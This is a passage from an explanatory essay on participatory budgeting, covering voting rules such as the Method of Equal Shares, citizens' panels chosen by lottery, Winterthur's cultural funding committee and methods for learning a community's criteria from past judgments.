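Some council staff told McDonough that community development workers should help select projects, because they would know which ones were likely to be vandalised within a week. Their local knowledge would inform the check, but involving them would also give more people on the council's side a say in what residents could vote on. Residents could write the eligibility rules themselves, as the Winterthur committee wrote its impact fields, and leave officials to apply them.

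A city can also determine much of the outcome by dividing the budget in advance. Warsaw splits about €30 million a year among a citywide pool, its 18 districts and smaller local areas. Residents can choose among projects in their district, but the district's share limits how much funding those projects can receive.

### Counting the votes

After residents vote, a voting rule selects projects that fit within the budget. *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting* (Baychkov, Brill and Utke, 2026) describes the two main rules. One of these, the greedy rule, funds projects in order of votes, starting with the most popular and skipping any that the remaining money can't cover.

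The Method of Equal Shares takes more steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. With a budget B and n voters, each starts with B/n. This money is virtual, and voters never handle it.
2. For each unfunded project, check whether its supporters have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. For each project that passes, find the lowest maximum payment per supporter that would cover the cost. Supporters with less money than this put in everything they have left.
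4. Fund the project with the lowest maximum payment, and deduct the payments from its supporters' money.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no project's supporters can afford it.

If each approval counts as one unit of utility, the maximum payment ρ for a project is the solution to

sum over the project's supporters of min(money left, ρ) = cost of the project

Suppose 100 residents share a budget of 100,000, with 55 living in the north of a town and 45 in the south. Three projects are on the ballot.

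| Project | Cost | Approvals | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 60,000 | 55, all northern | 1,091 |
| Road | 40,000 | 50, all northern | 800 |
| Library | 30,000 | 38, all southern | 789 |

The greedy rule funds the hall and then the road, which together use up the budget. The north has 55% of the voters but gets all the money.

Under Equal Shares, each resident starts with 1,000. The hall cannot be funded because its supporters would have to pay 1,091 each. The library requires the lowest payment per supporter, so the rule funds it first and takes 789 from each of its 38 supporters. The road comes next, at 800 from each of its 50 supporters. The process then stops, with only 15,000 left among the hall's supporters. Both halves of the town get a project, but the most popular project, the hall, is not funded and 30,000 remains unspent.

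The result can also depend on how the rule measures what voters gain from a project. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide on the method's website, gives each approval a utility of 1, as in this example. Baychkov and colleagues instead set a supporter's utility equal to the project's cost, so a voter who supports both a 40,000 road and a 10,000 bus shelter gains four times as much from the road. The rule then compares payments per unit of cost, which favours projects with many supporters over cheap ones.

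Suppose the ballot also includes a bus shelter costing 10,000, approved by 20 of the road's 50 supporters. If each approval counts as one unit of utility, the shelter wins first, at 500 per supporter, and the library wins next. The road's supporters still have exactly the 40,000 the road costs, because the 20 who paid for the shelter have 500 each and the other 30 have 1,000 each, so all three projects win. If utility equals cost, the road wins first. The shelter's supporters then have 200 each, or 4,000 in all, and can't afford it. The votes are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the measure of utility is deciding how much a project's cost should count.

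### What to do with the leftover money

Equal Shares leaves money unspent when the supporters of each remaining project don't have enough money left between them to pay for it. In the original example, 12,000 of the unspent 30,000 belongs to people who approved only the hall or nothing. In real elections, the method on its own spends an average of about 45% of the budget, so cities combine it with a completion rule.

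One option is to run the greedy rule on the money left over. With the bus shelter on the ballot and utility equal to cost, this would fund the shelter from the leftover 30,000. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) names a different rule, "add-one", as the most common. Add-one raises every voter's share slightly, as if the budget were larger, and runs the whole method again. This repeats until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. The city then uses the last result it can afford.

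Neither rule can spend the remaining 30,000 in the example with three projects. The greedy rule can't buy the hall, which costs 60,000. Under add-one, nothing changes until each resident's virtual share reaches about 1,819, when residents can afford the hall as well as the library and the road. All three would cost 130,000, which is over budget, so the town reverts to the previous result. It could save the 30,000 for the following year.

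Completion also weakens the method's equality between voters, because some end up directing more real money than others. Asking people to vote for several projects reduces this problem, because a voter who supports only one project cannot use their share elsewhere if it loses.

Equal Shares can leave a large majority of voters without any project they supported. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) gives the example of Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, where this would have happened to 97% of voters. To see how, suppose 97 of 100 residents want a swimming pool that costs the whole budget of 100,000, and the other three want a bench that costs 3,000. The pool's supporters have only 97,000 between them, so the rule funds the bench, and the town can then no longer afford the pool. The paper's remedy, bounded overspending, lets voters spend somewhat more than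 their equal shares.

### Aarau and Wieliczka

The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in 2023 to distribute about CHF 50,000. Residents proposed 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot. Each voter spread 10 points over at least three projects, a minimum intended to stop people from putting everything on one favourite (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). The 1,703 voters included immigrants and children over 15. The city completed the result with add-one, then used the greedy rule to spend any remaining money.

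*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the greedy rule would have funded seven. Five of the city's districts gained projects and none lost any. The most prominent project to miss out was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular, which would have taken 40% of the budget. About 34% of voters had given it points, but their combined initial shares would not have covered its cost.

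The comparison applies the greedy rule to votes that people cast under Equal Shares. Residents knew which rule the city would use when they proposed their ideas, and they may have suggested cheaper projects because of it. The ballot would probably have looked different if the city had announced the greedy rule from the start. The figures are therefore reliable on what the rule did with these votes, but less reliable on what Aarau would have funded without Equal Shares.

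The share of survey respondents who preferred the method to the greedy rule rose from 54% before the vote to 80% after it, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Many supporters of the wild bees project also preferred it. But Pournaras and colleagues found that only 41% thought it fair that popular projects may struggle to win funding, which is the method's main drawback. People seem to have liked the longer list of winners more than the principle behind it. The researchers had helped to design the process, and only 808 people took the survey after voting.

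By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 winning projects were complete and five had received extensions. The other three could not go ahead, mainly because of feasibility and cost. All three were among the 11 most popular projects, and two of them would also have won under the greedy rule, so funding more projects does not appear to have caused the failures.

Wieliczka, a town in southern Poland, used Equal Shares the same year for its Green Million programme. The method funded 30 of 64 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded 23. The second most popular project lost because it would have taken 10% of the budget with the approval of only 8.9%. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, an analysis on the method's website, found that Equal Shares left far fewer voters with no influence on the result and kept projects in the south of the municipality from being shut out.

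The programme's theme also had a large effect. The organisers wanted environmental projects, and most proposals concerned greenery, public space or environmental protection. Residents could spread the money more evenly among themselves, but the organisers had already decided what kind of benefit it should provide.

### Which kinds of project gain and lose

In most places, changing the voting rule would also move money between types of project. In *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) recalculated the winners of 345 past elections under Equal Shares with a completion rule. Nearly all of these elections had used the greedy rule. Each project had labels for the areas it was meant to affect, such as health, sport, or public transport and roads.

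Under Equal Shares, public space's share of spending fell by an average of 7 percentage points, urban greenery's by 6, and transport and roads' by 5. Education, culture and welfare gained. The share of requested money that projects won rose by 25 percentage points for welfare, 20 for culture and 15 for education. More projects won overall, and the share of proposals for disabled people that won funding rose from 28% to 62%.

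Cost explains only part of the shift. Infrastructure is expensive, and under Equal Shares an expensive project needs many supporters with money left. But greenery's share of spending also fell among the cheapest projects, by about 5 percentage points. Under the greedy rule, greenery and public space projects had won more often than their share of the proposals would suggest, and welfare projects less often. Equal Shares partly reduced these imbalances.

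Maharjan and colleagues use "impact loss" and "impact gain" to describe these shifts in the labels on the winning projects. They didn't measure whether a park did more good than a reading group, so the study doesn't show whether residents are better off when a city moves money from parks to education. It also doesn't capture how people would respond to the new rule. In Wieliczka, public space gained 6 points of spending, although the earlier elections had pointed to a loss of 7. In Aarau, education lost money, although the same elections had pointed to a gain.

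Maharjan and colleagues suggest breaking large projects into smaller ones, for example by extending a network of cycle lanes a little at a time. This would suit projects that are useful in parts, but not a bridge. Another possibility is to reserve some money for big, popular projects. Baychkov and colleagues propose mixed rules, which might use the greedy rule for the first 60% of the budget and Equal Shares for the remaining 40%. The split would be another weight for someone to set. The second stage can take account of who has already benefited, so that voters who won nothing in the first stage have more to spend. In tests on real elections, such mixtures could offer a good balance between total support and proportionality.

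### What proportionality guarantees

Proportionality means that a group of voters with shared preferences should influence a share of the outcome roughly matching its size. Skowron (2026) formalizes this idea in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*. A group is cohesive if its members agree on the value of a set of projects and their proportional share of the budget could pay for that set. The standard, extended justified representation, requires that at least one member of every cohesive group get at least as much value from the winning projects as the group agrees it would get from its own set.

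A promise to one member may sound weak, but it applies to smaller groups as well. If the satisfied member leaves, the others may still form a cohesive group with a claim of its own. By repeating this step, Skowron shows that when an outcome meets the standard, the group's average value must be at least

(α − u) / 2

where α is the value the group could have bought for itself and u is the highest value that any voter places on a single project.

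Equal Shares comes within one project of the standard. Baychkov and colleagues use a version that anyone can check by hand when utility equals cost. Take any group of voters who all approve a project that lost. For at least one of them, the following must hold:

cost of the winning projects that the voter approves + cost of the losing project > the group's share of the budget

The greedy result in the town fails this test because the library's 38 supporters have a share of 38,000, enough to pay for the 30,000 library, yet none of them approved a winning project. The Equal Shares result passes because the hall alone costs more than its 55 supporters' share of 55,000.

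But the swimming pool case also satisfies the guarantee. The pool's 97 supporters have a share of 97,000 and the pool costs 100,000, so the guarantee allows them to end up with nothing. The guarantee also does little for people who disagree among themselves. If the 38 southerners had each asked for a different 30,000 project, none of them could have afforded theirs with 1,000, however badly the south needed investment. The guarantee protects cohesive minorities, which in practice may mean those with an association or a school to organise them.

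Proportionality also doesn't measure a project's merit. The calculation uses costs and votes, so it would treat a library that nobody visits the same as one where hundreds of children learn to read, if both cost the same and the same people voted for them. Residents who don't vote have no share to spend, even if a project would change their street.

An equal share also doesn't account for what people already have. Extremo Sul had less than 2% of Porto Alegre's population but received 9.9% of the paving in 1997, because the council had decided that unpaved streets should count toward an area's share. In a citywide vote using Equal Shares, each voter there would have started with the same amount as a voter in Centro, and the area's total would have been smaller for every resident who didn't vote.

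## Citizens' panels that write and weight the criteria

In Porto Alegre, residents who wanted to help set the weights had to attend the assemblies and win election to the budget council. A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lottery, so people who would never have stood for election can become members. They usually hear evidence and discuss it with a facilitator over several meetings, but their recommendations are normally only advisory. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) recounts that a Citizens' Assembly in Ireland recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and that voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Winterthur's Kultur Komitee has more power because its members both write the criteria and award the money.

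### Drawing the panel

Organisers first invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the panel from those who accept. Some groups accept more readily than others, so a second purely random draw would tend to produce a panel that is older and better educated than the population. Organisers therefore set quotas. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of a panel of 100 that must include exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.

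Quotas correct the panel's make-up but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose half of a city's adults have a degree, but 70 of the 100 volunteers do. If the panel needs 20 members with a degree and 20 without, a volunteer with a degree has a 29% chance of a seat (20 of 70), and a volunteer without one has a 67% chance (20 of 30). *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) treats it as a core principle of sortition that these chances should be as equal as the quotas allow.

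With several overlapping quotas, it can be hard to tell whether any combination of volunteers meets them all. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. When many combinations meet the quotas, the organisers also need a rule for choosing among them. One approach evens out the volunteers' chances as far as the quotas allow. *Maximally Random Sortition* instead proposes giving every valid panel the same chance. This is appealing because it leaves the organisers no discretion that could arouse suspicion. Drawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas would take far too long, so the paper provides a faster algorithm that approximates the same draw.

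Some members then drop out on or around the first day, which can upset the balance again. Quotas balance only the traits they cover. If most of the people who agree to spend their weekends on cultural grants are keen theatre-goers, most of the panel will be too, even with the right mix of ages and qualifications.

Even a randomly selected panel differs from the population by chance. If half of all residents favoured a criterion, its support on a random panel of 38 would fall between about 34% and 66% in 19 draws out of 20. On a panel of 150, the range would be about 42% to 58%. A larger panel tends to match the population more closely, but it costs more and leaves each member less time to speak.

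### What deliberation should add

A ballot records what people want when they fill it in. Deliberation is meant to improve on that by giving them information they lacked and making them explain their choices to people who don't share their tastes. It also encourages them to judge on behalf of residents who aren't present. A panel member who would never go to a puppet show might still support one because it would reach children in a neighbourhood with no theatre.

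Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, cite earlier work arguing that groups in discussion drift towards middle-ground choices and neglect niche interests. They also say a vote can help by ending the discussion, counting everyone equally and preserving dissent.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed that a panel's decision should approximate what the whole population would decide if everyone deliberated, a standard that *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) adopts. Nobody can observe that hypothetical decision, so researchers rely on indirect tests, most commonly asking the panel the same questions before and after the discussion. At a December 2024 workshop in Taipei run by the consultation project vTaiwan, participants rated contested statements on a five-point scale, discussed them and rated them again. Yang and Bachmann propose four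 measures for such data: the share of people who changed their answer, the change in the average, the share who gave the majority's answer, and the spread of the answers.

All four detect movement, but it may come from a good argument or from a forceful speaker. Giving some panels the evidence without the discussion would help separate the effects of evidence and discussion. Organisers could also convene several panels on the same question. If these panels chose very different weights after hearing the same evidence, the weights would depend more on who took part than on the reasons. Organisers could also compare a panel's decisions with the votes its members cast beforehand, which the 2024 round in Winterthur made possible.

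### The 2024 trial

That year, 134 projects applied and 56 reached the shortlist. The committee's 37 members voted online, marking every shortlisted project they approved of. When 35 of them met on 13 April, a screen with a slider showed which projects the Method of Equal Shares would fund, based on those votes, at any budget up to CHF 380,000. The members decided to let the method allocate half the money. It selected 18 projects, by Yang and Bachmann's count, and the members approved the list with one small change to a budget.

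They allocated the other half through discussion. Software placed the members on a two-dimensional map according to their online votes and divided the map into six wedges with about the same number of people in each. In the first round, each wedge formed a group, so that people talked with others who had voted similarly. This was meant to give minority preferences a chance to develop before they met opposition. In the second round, the organisers mixed the groups. Each group in each round ranked five projects, giving five points to its first choice and one to its last, and the totals decided which projects won.

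Seven of the 17 projects chosen this way would also have won if the online votes had decided the second half of the budget, so discussion changed ten of the awards. Yang and Bachmann attribute seven of the ten mainly to the like-minded groups and three to the mixed ones. The mixed groups' points correlated significantly with the earlier votes (p = 0.0005), while the like-minded groups' points did not (p = 0.094). People in the mixed groups also more often used sticky notes to vote among themselves. When members disagreed, they may have resorted to voting, which added little to the votes they had already cast online.

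This contrast is less certain than the two p-values make it look, because finding one significant correlation and one non-significant one doesn't establish that the two differ. Every member also sat in a like-minded group first, so the differences could come from tiredness or from what people had heard in that round. The same caution applies to the members' own impressions. In the first round, 83% found it easy to reach a decision and 76% felt that the outcome reflected their preferences, compared with 65% and 55% in the second. One member said that stronger voices sometimes had more say in the groups.

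The trial also exposed two faults in the design. The most popular projects won through the online vote, so the committee's groups never discussed them and discussed borderline cases instead. Members still confused voting for what they liked with judging for the city, even after they had agreed on shared criteria.

### Fields with budgets of their own

For 2025, the organisers gave the two roles separate stages, with group judgments in the morning and personal votes in the afternoon. Both stages covered the full list of projects. The weights divided the half of the money allotted to the fields as follows.

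| Impact field | What the committee wanted to support | Weight | Approximate budget (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and learning | Projects that make people curious and teach them something new | 19% | 36,000 |
| Community and connection | Projects that reach many people and bring them together | 18% | 34,000 |
| Public space and accessibility | Culture that takes effect in public space | 15% | 28,000 |
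| Emotional impact | Projects that move people | 13% | 24,000 |
| Support for newcomers | Artists not yet established in the cultural scene | 11% | 21,000 |
| Audience creativity | Projects that inspire the audience to create | 10% | 19,000 |
| Nature and environment | Projects that take place in nature | 9% | 17,000 |
| Tradition and history | Projects that make customs and history visible | 6% | 11,000 |

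(The weights add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Small differences between these weights mean little. If members' allocations to a field typically differed from the average by one of their 15 points (6.7%), the average across 38 members would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Another committee drawn from the same volunteers could easily have put community ahead of curiosity, but would be unlikely to have put tradition first. The decision to split the money equally between fields and personal votes also rests on an average with a margin of error. The members' preferred shares for the fields averaged 49.5% with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 45% to 54%.

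The software treats each field as an additional voter with an unusually large budget. It converts the points that a member or a field's group gave to each project into a strength of support, u, between 0 and 1. The amount that a voter can offer a project is this strength multiplied by b, the money the voter has left. The total support for project p is the sum of these offers over all the members and fields:

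S(p) = sum of b × u(p)

A project is affordable if S(p) is at least as large as its cost, C(p). The software funds the affordable project with the largest total support and charges each of its backers a share of the cost:

payment = C(p) × (backer's offer / S(p))

It then subtracts these payments from the backers' budgets and repeats until no remaining project is affordable. This version starts with the project that attracts the most money, whereas the standard Method of Equal Shares starts with the one that requires the lowest payment per unit of utility.

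Suppose a project costs 14,000. One field has 36,000 left and supports the project with a strength of 0.25, so it offers 9,000. Twelve members have 5,000 each and support it with a strength of 0.2, so together they offer 12,000. Neither offer covers the cost alone, but the total of 21,000 does. Since the project needs only two-thirds of that, the software takes 6,000 from the field's budget and about 667 from each member's. The field now has 30,000 left, so its offer for another project that it supports with the same strength falls from 9,000 to 7,500.

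Converting raw points directly into strengths would count a field's weight twice, because fields with more weight had both more points to give and larger budgets. Yang and Scheurer recommend that future committees record each group's points as a share of the points it had available.

The published algorithm has no completion rule, such as add-one, to use up leftover money, yet this committee spent all but CHF 1,099 of its CHF 380,000. Members could cut any request by up to 20%, and often did, which may have helped. The software may also have done more than the published steps describe.

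Yang and Scheurer accept that people may dispute whether the result is still proportional. A field isn't a group of residents, so giving 19% of the field money to curiosity doesn't mean that 19% of the city wanted the money spent there. Any guarantee that like-minded members get a fair share can cover only the half of the money that members held as individuals.

### What the voting receipts show

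After the result, each member and each field received a voting receipt listing the projects their budget had helped to fund and the amount taken for each. A project's receipt shows who paid for it. In the example above, 43% came from the field and 57% from the members. A resident with access to all the receipts could add up the payments and check that the backers of each winning project had covered its cost.

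The receipts don't record reasons. They can show that the group for emotional impact gave money to a concert, but not what its members expected the audience to feel. Rejected applicants need a separate explanation, for example that a field's budget had already been spent on other projects. Yang and Scheurer suggest publishing such explanations along with the receipts, so that journalists and community groups can recalculate the result. They also warn that publication could compromise the privacy of members' votes.

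On the day, the organisers presented the result late and in a hurry. Several members said afterwards that they hadn't fully understood it. One said that some colleagues had distributed their points somewhat arbitrarily because they didn't realise that small projects needed fewer points than large ones. Of the 32 survey respondents, 10 said that the algorithm had influenced their decisions, 15 said that it hadn't, and 7 gave mixed or uncertain answers.

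Even so, 30 of the 32 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection. Some were relieved that a formula would balance things out, including one who admitted not quite understanding it. This is good evidence that the members trusted the organisers, but weaker evidence that they would endorse the rule if they understood it.

### More projects, but no better fit

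Yang and Scheurer also tested how well the winners matched the committee's values. Before the workshop, each member had read about 30 applications and tagged each with the fields it seemed to serve. The researchers used these tags to calculate a value score for the 43 winners and for the two lists the greedy rule would have produced. The winners scored 86.0, compared with 71.0 for the greedy list based on group points and 68.5 for the one based on personal votes.

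These scores are totals, and the lists differ in length. The 43 winners averaged 2.00 each. The greedy lists contained 33 and 35 projects, and their averages lie between 1.96 and 2.15, depending on which score belongs to which list. The winners therefore fitted the fields about as well per project as the greedy lists did, and their total was higher because more projects were funded.

The committee did get a higher score for its money, since all three lists cost about the same. But the score doesn't depend on a project's size, so a CHF 3,000 concert counts as much as a CHF 30,000 festival with the same tags. If the festival had applied as two halves, its contribution to the score would have doubled without the public seeing anything more.

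A city might still prefer many small projects to a few large ones, perhaps to involve more artists. But that preference wasn't among the eight fields, and a project's cost had no detectable effect on whether members gave it personal points. The average award was CHF 8,812, compared with CHF 10,855 and CHF 11,476 on the greedy lists. The difference appears to come mostly from the rule, so anyone who adopts the method would also be favouring small projects.

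The mix of fields among the winners closely matched the weights, but so did the mix in both greedy lists, even the one that used only personal votes. The fields' separate budgets therefore can't explain much of the match. Yang and Scheurer suggest that the morning's discussions had already shaped the personal votes. Applicants may also have tailored their projects to the fields listed in the call. Comparing the winners with all 121 applications would show how much the selection contributed.

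### Learning or conformity?

Before casting their personal votes in the afternoon, members saw how many points the morning's groups had given each project. To examine how discussion might have shaped these votes, Yang and Scheurer used a statistical model to estimate which factors predicted whether a member would give a project any personal points. The results are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each factor, with the other factors held constant. A ratio above 1 means that members were more likely to support a project when that factor was higher.

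| Factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Support from groups the member wasn't in | 2.94 |
| Support from the member's second group | 1.86 |
| Support from the member's first group | 1.70 |
| Online rating before the workshop | 1.69 |
| Similarity to the member's own "ideal" project | 1.12 (not significant) |
| Project's cost | 1.03 (not significant) |
| Group support beyond what the online ratings predicted | 0.38 |

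Support from other groups was the strongest positive factor. Its odds ratio of 2.94 would raise a member's chance of supporting a project from, say, 10% to about 25%.

Members may have learned from the other groups, which had spent the morning examining projects that a member might never have read closely, and whose points summarized what they had found. Members may also have conformed because disagreeing felt awkward or because they were tired. Or they may have assigned points tactically, since a project with broad support was more likely to win and so was a safer use of points. One member said they hadn't considered projects without a chance of winning. Finally, the groups and the individual may have independently liked the same good project.

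The 2.94 also has to be read with the 0.38 at the bottom of the table. When a project did unexpectedly well with the groups, both factors rose. If each rose by one standard deviation, the combined odds ratio would be 2.94 × 0.38, or about 1.1, almost no change. So the large figure mainly describes projects whose group support was in line with their earlier ratings. Members who copied the groups should have followed the surprising endorsements too. But members who tactically withheld points from safe-looking projects could have cancelled out conformity among others. The two factors also overlap so much that each estimate is hard to interpret alone.

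An experiment could help test whether seeing the group totals influences members' personal votes. The organisers could show the totals to a random half of the members before the personal vote and hide them from the other half. If the first half voted closer to the totals than the second, that would show influence, and asking those members for their reasons would help distinguish learning from deference. Yang and Scheurer suggest hiding the totals from everyone wherever independent votes matter more than mutual influence.

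Members' own accounts provide some evidence that they learned, though more about culture in general than about particular projects. In the survey, 15 of the 32 said their perspective had changed. One at first found it odd that most of the money went to artists as wages, then decided that this was the point of the funding. Members could probably have learned more from the discussions if they had prepared better. They had read only about a quarter of the applications before the workshop, so they spent much of the morning reading instead of weighing arguments. Yang and Scheurer now recommend groups of four to six people with no more than 20 projects each.

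Some confusion between the two roles remained even after they were separated. The afternoon was meant for personal preferences, but one member stopped giving points to the projects they cared about most because of how the algorithm worked.

### The foundation's own evaluation

Yang, who led the 2025 study, had helped to design the process, and Scheurer is listed as one of the committee's two project managers in *Grantmaking*, a page on the website of SKKG, the funding foundation. The paper acknowledges the risk of bias. The foundation has also published an evaluation of the previous three rounds, Stauffiger (2025), in *Partizipativ fördern. Gemeinsam lernen* ("Participatory funding. Learning together"). Stauffiger also works for the foundation, so the evaluation isn't independent, and the people interviewed had all taken part or already shown an interest. It still gives a franker account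 than the paper of who joins the committee and how they decide.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents invited | 200 | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Committee members | 21 | 12 | 37 | 38 |
| Women | 19% | 42% | 62% | 49% |
| Members with tertiary education | 68% | 80% | 49% | 62% |

(The 2025 figures come from Yang and Scheurer.)

The first committee was four-fifths male. For 2024, the organisers weighted the draw so that 60% of invitations went to women and 60% to people under 45. They also invited more people and cut the time required from 40 hours to 31.5. The 2024 committee came much closer to the general population in education, where the comparable figure is 46%, and 22% of its members weren't Swiss citizens. Because the organisers made all three changes at once, Stauffiger can't say which worked.

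The improvement didn't fully last. The 2025 committee had no demographic quotas. Its median age was 52, and only three members were 30 or younger. The organisers paid each member CHF 500 and set up a fund for people with caring duties or lost earnings, but volunteers still tended to be older and better educated than other residents.

Members' interest in culture may be a more important difference than their education or age. In all three earlier rounds, members took part in more cultural activities and did more voluntary work than the average Swiss resident. About half of those surveyed after the second and third rounds (19 of 39) gave an interest in culture as a reason for joining. Stauffiger points out that the project was meant to involve the potential audience for culture, not to win over people who have no interest in it, which makes the committee's make-up less of a problem. But residents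 who rarely attend cultural events might have weighted the fields differently, perhaps giving more weight to public space, and a quota on age or education wouldn't bring them in.

According to the evaluation, most members did not rely exclusively on the criteria they had written. Many consulted the shared list only when in doubt and otherwise applied their own standards, such as affordable tickets, a large audience or benefits for young people. Some went by gut feeling. One member asked why the committee drew up a common list at all if everyone then decided individually. Another, by contrast, feared that agreeing on criteria would lead the committee to choose average projects over bolder ones.

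The 2025 design partly addresses the first complaint, because half of the money could be spent only through the fields. Members still decided for themselves what counted as serving a field. A project could bring people together by filling a hall once or by running a weekly choir for twelve people, and the 18% weight gave members no basis for choosing between them.

Of the eight applicants the foundation interviewed about the earlier rounds, one described writing for an unknown lay panel as fishing in the dark, and experienced fundraisers missed having the clear expectations that other funders set. Three experts on cultural funding worried that committee members lacked an overview of the field, and said it was hard to tell what the committee would support without clearly defined criteria. Printing the eight fields in the 2025 call should have made this clearer. All eight applicants wanted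 residents to have more say in cultural funding, but none wanted them to decide everything alone.

According to city staff, 30% to 50% of the projects the committee funded could not have received money under the city's own criteria. This is the clearest sign that the process changed who got funded. However, much of the change comes from a rule the committee members didn't write. The project managers had opened the call to amateurs, whereas professional experience often matters elsewhere. 61% of applicants had made five or fewer funding applications before.

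The managers also changed the application form after the first round, replacing a question about the project's impact with one about how an audience member would feel after experiencing it. Some applicants say the committee led them to think more about their audience. The new question is easier to answer, but it directs attention to an evening's experience and away from anything that develops later, such as an archive or a young artist's career. The members inherited this emphasis before they wrote any criteria.

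Since completing the evaluation in September 2024, the foundation has run the 2025 round and approved three more rounds. Stauffiger recommends surveying former members, because questionnaires at the end of a round can't detect lasting effects. To begin following up the projects, each member of the 2025 committee chose one or two winners to mentor over the following year and report back on. Neither evaluation measures how the funded projects affected their audiences, so it is unknown whether the committee's criteria led to better choices than a professional jury's would have.

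## Learning a community's criteria from its past judgments

Most members of Winterthur's earlier committees judged partly by their own standards, even after agreeing on a shared list. A community can also collect its members' judgments first, then estimate the preference function that best explains them.

In 2013, the organisers of AAAI, a large AI conference, learned how hard it is to write a rule that turns scores on separate criteria into an overall recommendation. They asked reviewers to score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria. Under their instructions, a paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s. The organisers wanted to favour exciting, imperfect papers over safe ones, but a clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect would also have qualified. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*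 (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) uses this example to argue for learning the rule from the reviews themselves.

The data for this are past judgments that include both criterion scores and an overall score. The model is

overall score = f(criterion scores) + noise

where f is the preference function. The noise covers differences between judges, a judge's own inconsistency, and anything that mattered to the judge but wasn't among the criteria.

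### Weights and thresholds

The simplest choice for f is a weighted sum. A computer finds the weights that bring the predicted overall scores closest to the real ones, and anyone can read the result. But a weighted sum assumes that an extra point on one criterion is always worth the same, whatever the project's other scores.

Suppose a community cares about safety and benefit, each scored from 1 to 5. A project's overall score is its benefit score, or 0 if its safety score is below 3.

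| Project | Safety | Benefit | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Let s be the weight on safety and b the weight on benefit. A beats B only if 3s + 2b is greater than 2s + 4b, which means s must be greater than 2b. C beats D only if 3s + 4b is greater than 4s + 2b, which means s must be less than 2b. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, and collecting more judgments from the community would not change that.

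The rule does fit Kitch and Shah's weaker assumption that a better score never lowers the total. They cite interviews by Keswani and colleagues about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express.

An analyst who suspects a threshold can add one to the linear model, along with terms for criteria that matter more in combination. Kitch and Shah prove that these extended models also fail to capture some never-decreasing functions. They describe the worst-case error as equal to that of random guessing "up to a constant factor", but the factor is large. In their main two-criterion construction, the proof guarantees only that the typical error is at least about 1.5 points on a scale of 100. More data would never remove this error, but the proof gives little indication of how large it would be in practice.

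A more practical danger is misreading the weights. Suppose judges give a proposal 1 if it is both feasible and novel, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. They see 10 proposals with both qualities, 5 that are only feasible and 20 that are only novel. The best-fitting weighted sum, with no constant term, gives feasibility a weight of 0.57 and novelty 0.14. Feasibility appears four times as important only because the judges happened to see four times as many proposals that were only novel as proposals that were only feasible. A community that published these weights as its values would misrepresent what it values.

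### Fitting a more flexible function

A function that merely never decreases can follow almost any pattern, including accidents in a small set of data. Kitch and Shah therefore penalise it for straying from a straight-line model. Their method looks for the never-decreasing function f and the linear function g that together minimise

average of (f − actual overall score)² + λ × average of (f − g)²

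When λ is zero, only the fit to the data counts. As λ grows, f moves towards a weighted sum. The method fits f on three-quarters of the judgments for a range of values of λ, keeps the value that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refits f on all the judgments. For a combination of scores that no judge has given, it usually sets f to the midpoint of the range allowed by the rule that f never decreases.

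Kitch and Shah tested the method on hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, where guests give an overall score and rate six criteria, such as service, location and cleanliness. On reviews from 2019, the method had an average squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.245 for linear regression. No never-decreasing function could have had an error below about 0.204 on the test data. Across four sets of reviews, the method reduced the total error by 8–12% and the avoidable part by 54–69%. It is therefore only modestly better at predicting one guest's score, but much better at describing what guests in general care about.

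The fitted function also showed that one terrible feature lowers the overall score much more than one excellent feature raises it, a pattern that weights would have hidden. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall score considerably, while raising it from four to five made almost no difference.

These data sets contained between about 197,000 and 371,000 reviews, far more than a community fund will ever have. In simulations with two criteria and a function that a weighted sum can't capture, linear regression's error was only 1.2 times the new method's when both had 50 judgments, but more than 13 times when both had 1,000. The number of criteria matters even more, because the method's guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of judgments and d the number of criteria. Halving that error takes about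 four times as much data with two criteria and 256 times as much with eight, the number of fields in Winterthur. A small fund would do better to score fewer criteria, or to ask its members directly about thresholds.

### When reviewers weigh criteria differently

Reviewers can weigh the same criteria differently, which the philosopher Carole Lee calls commensuration bias. To measure it, Kitch and Shah fitted one function that predicts the overall rating from the criterion scores to all 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. Unlike the hotel guests, reviewers rewarded an improvement on one criterion most when the other scores were already high. An extra point raised the overall rating by about 1.2 when the other scores were 3 or 4, but by only about 0.4 when they were 1 or 2.

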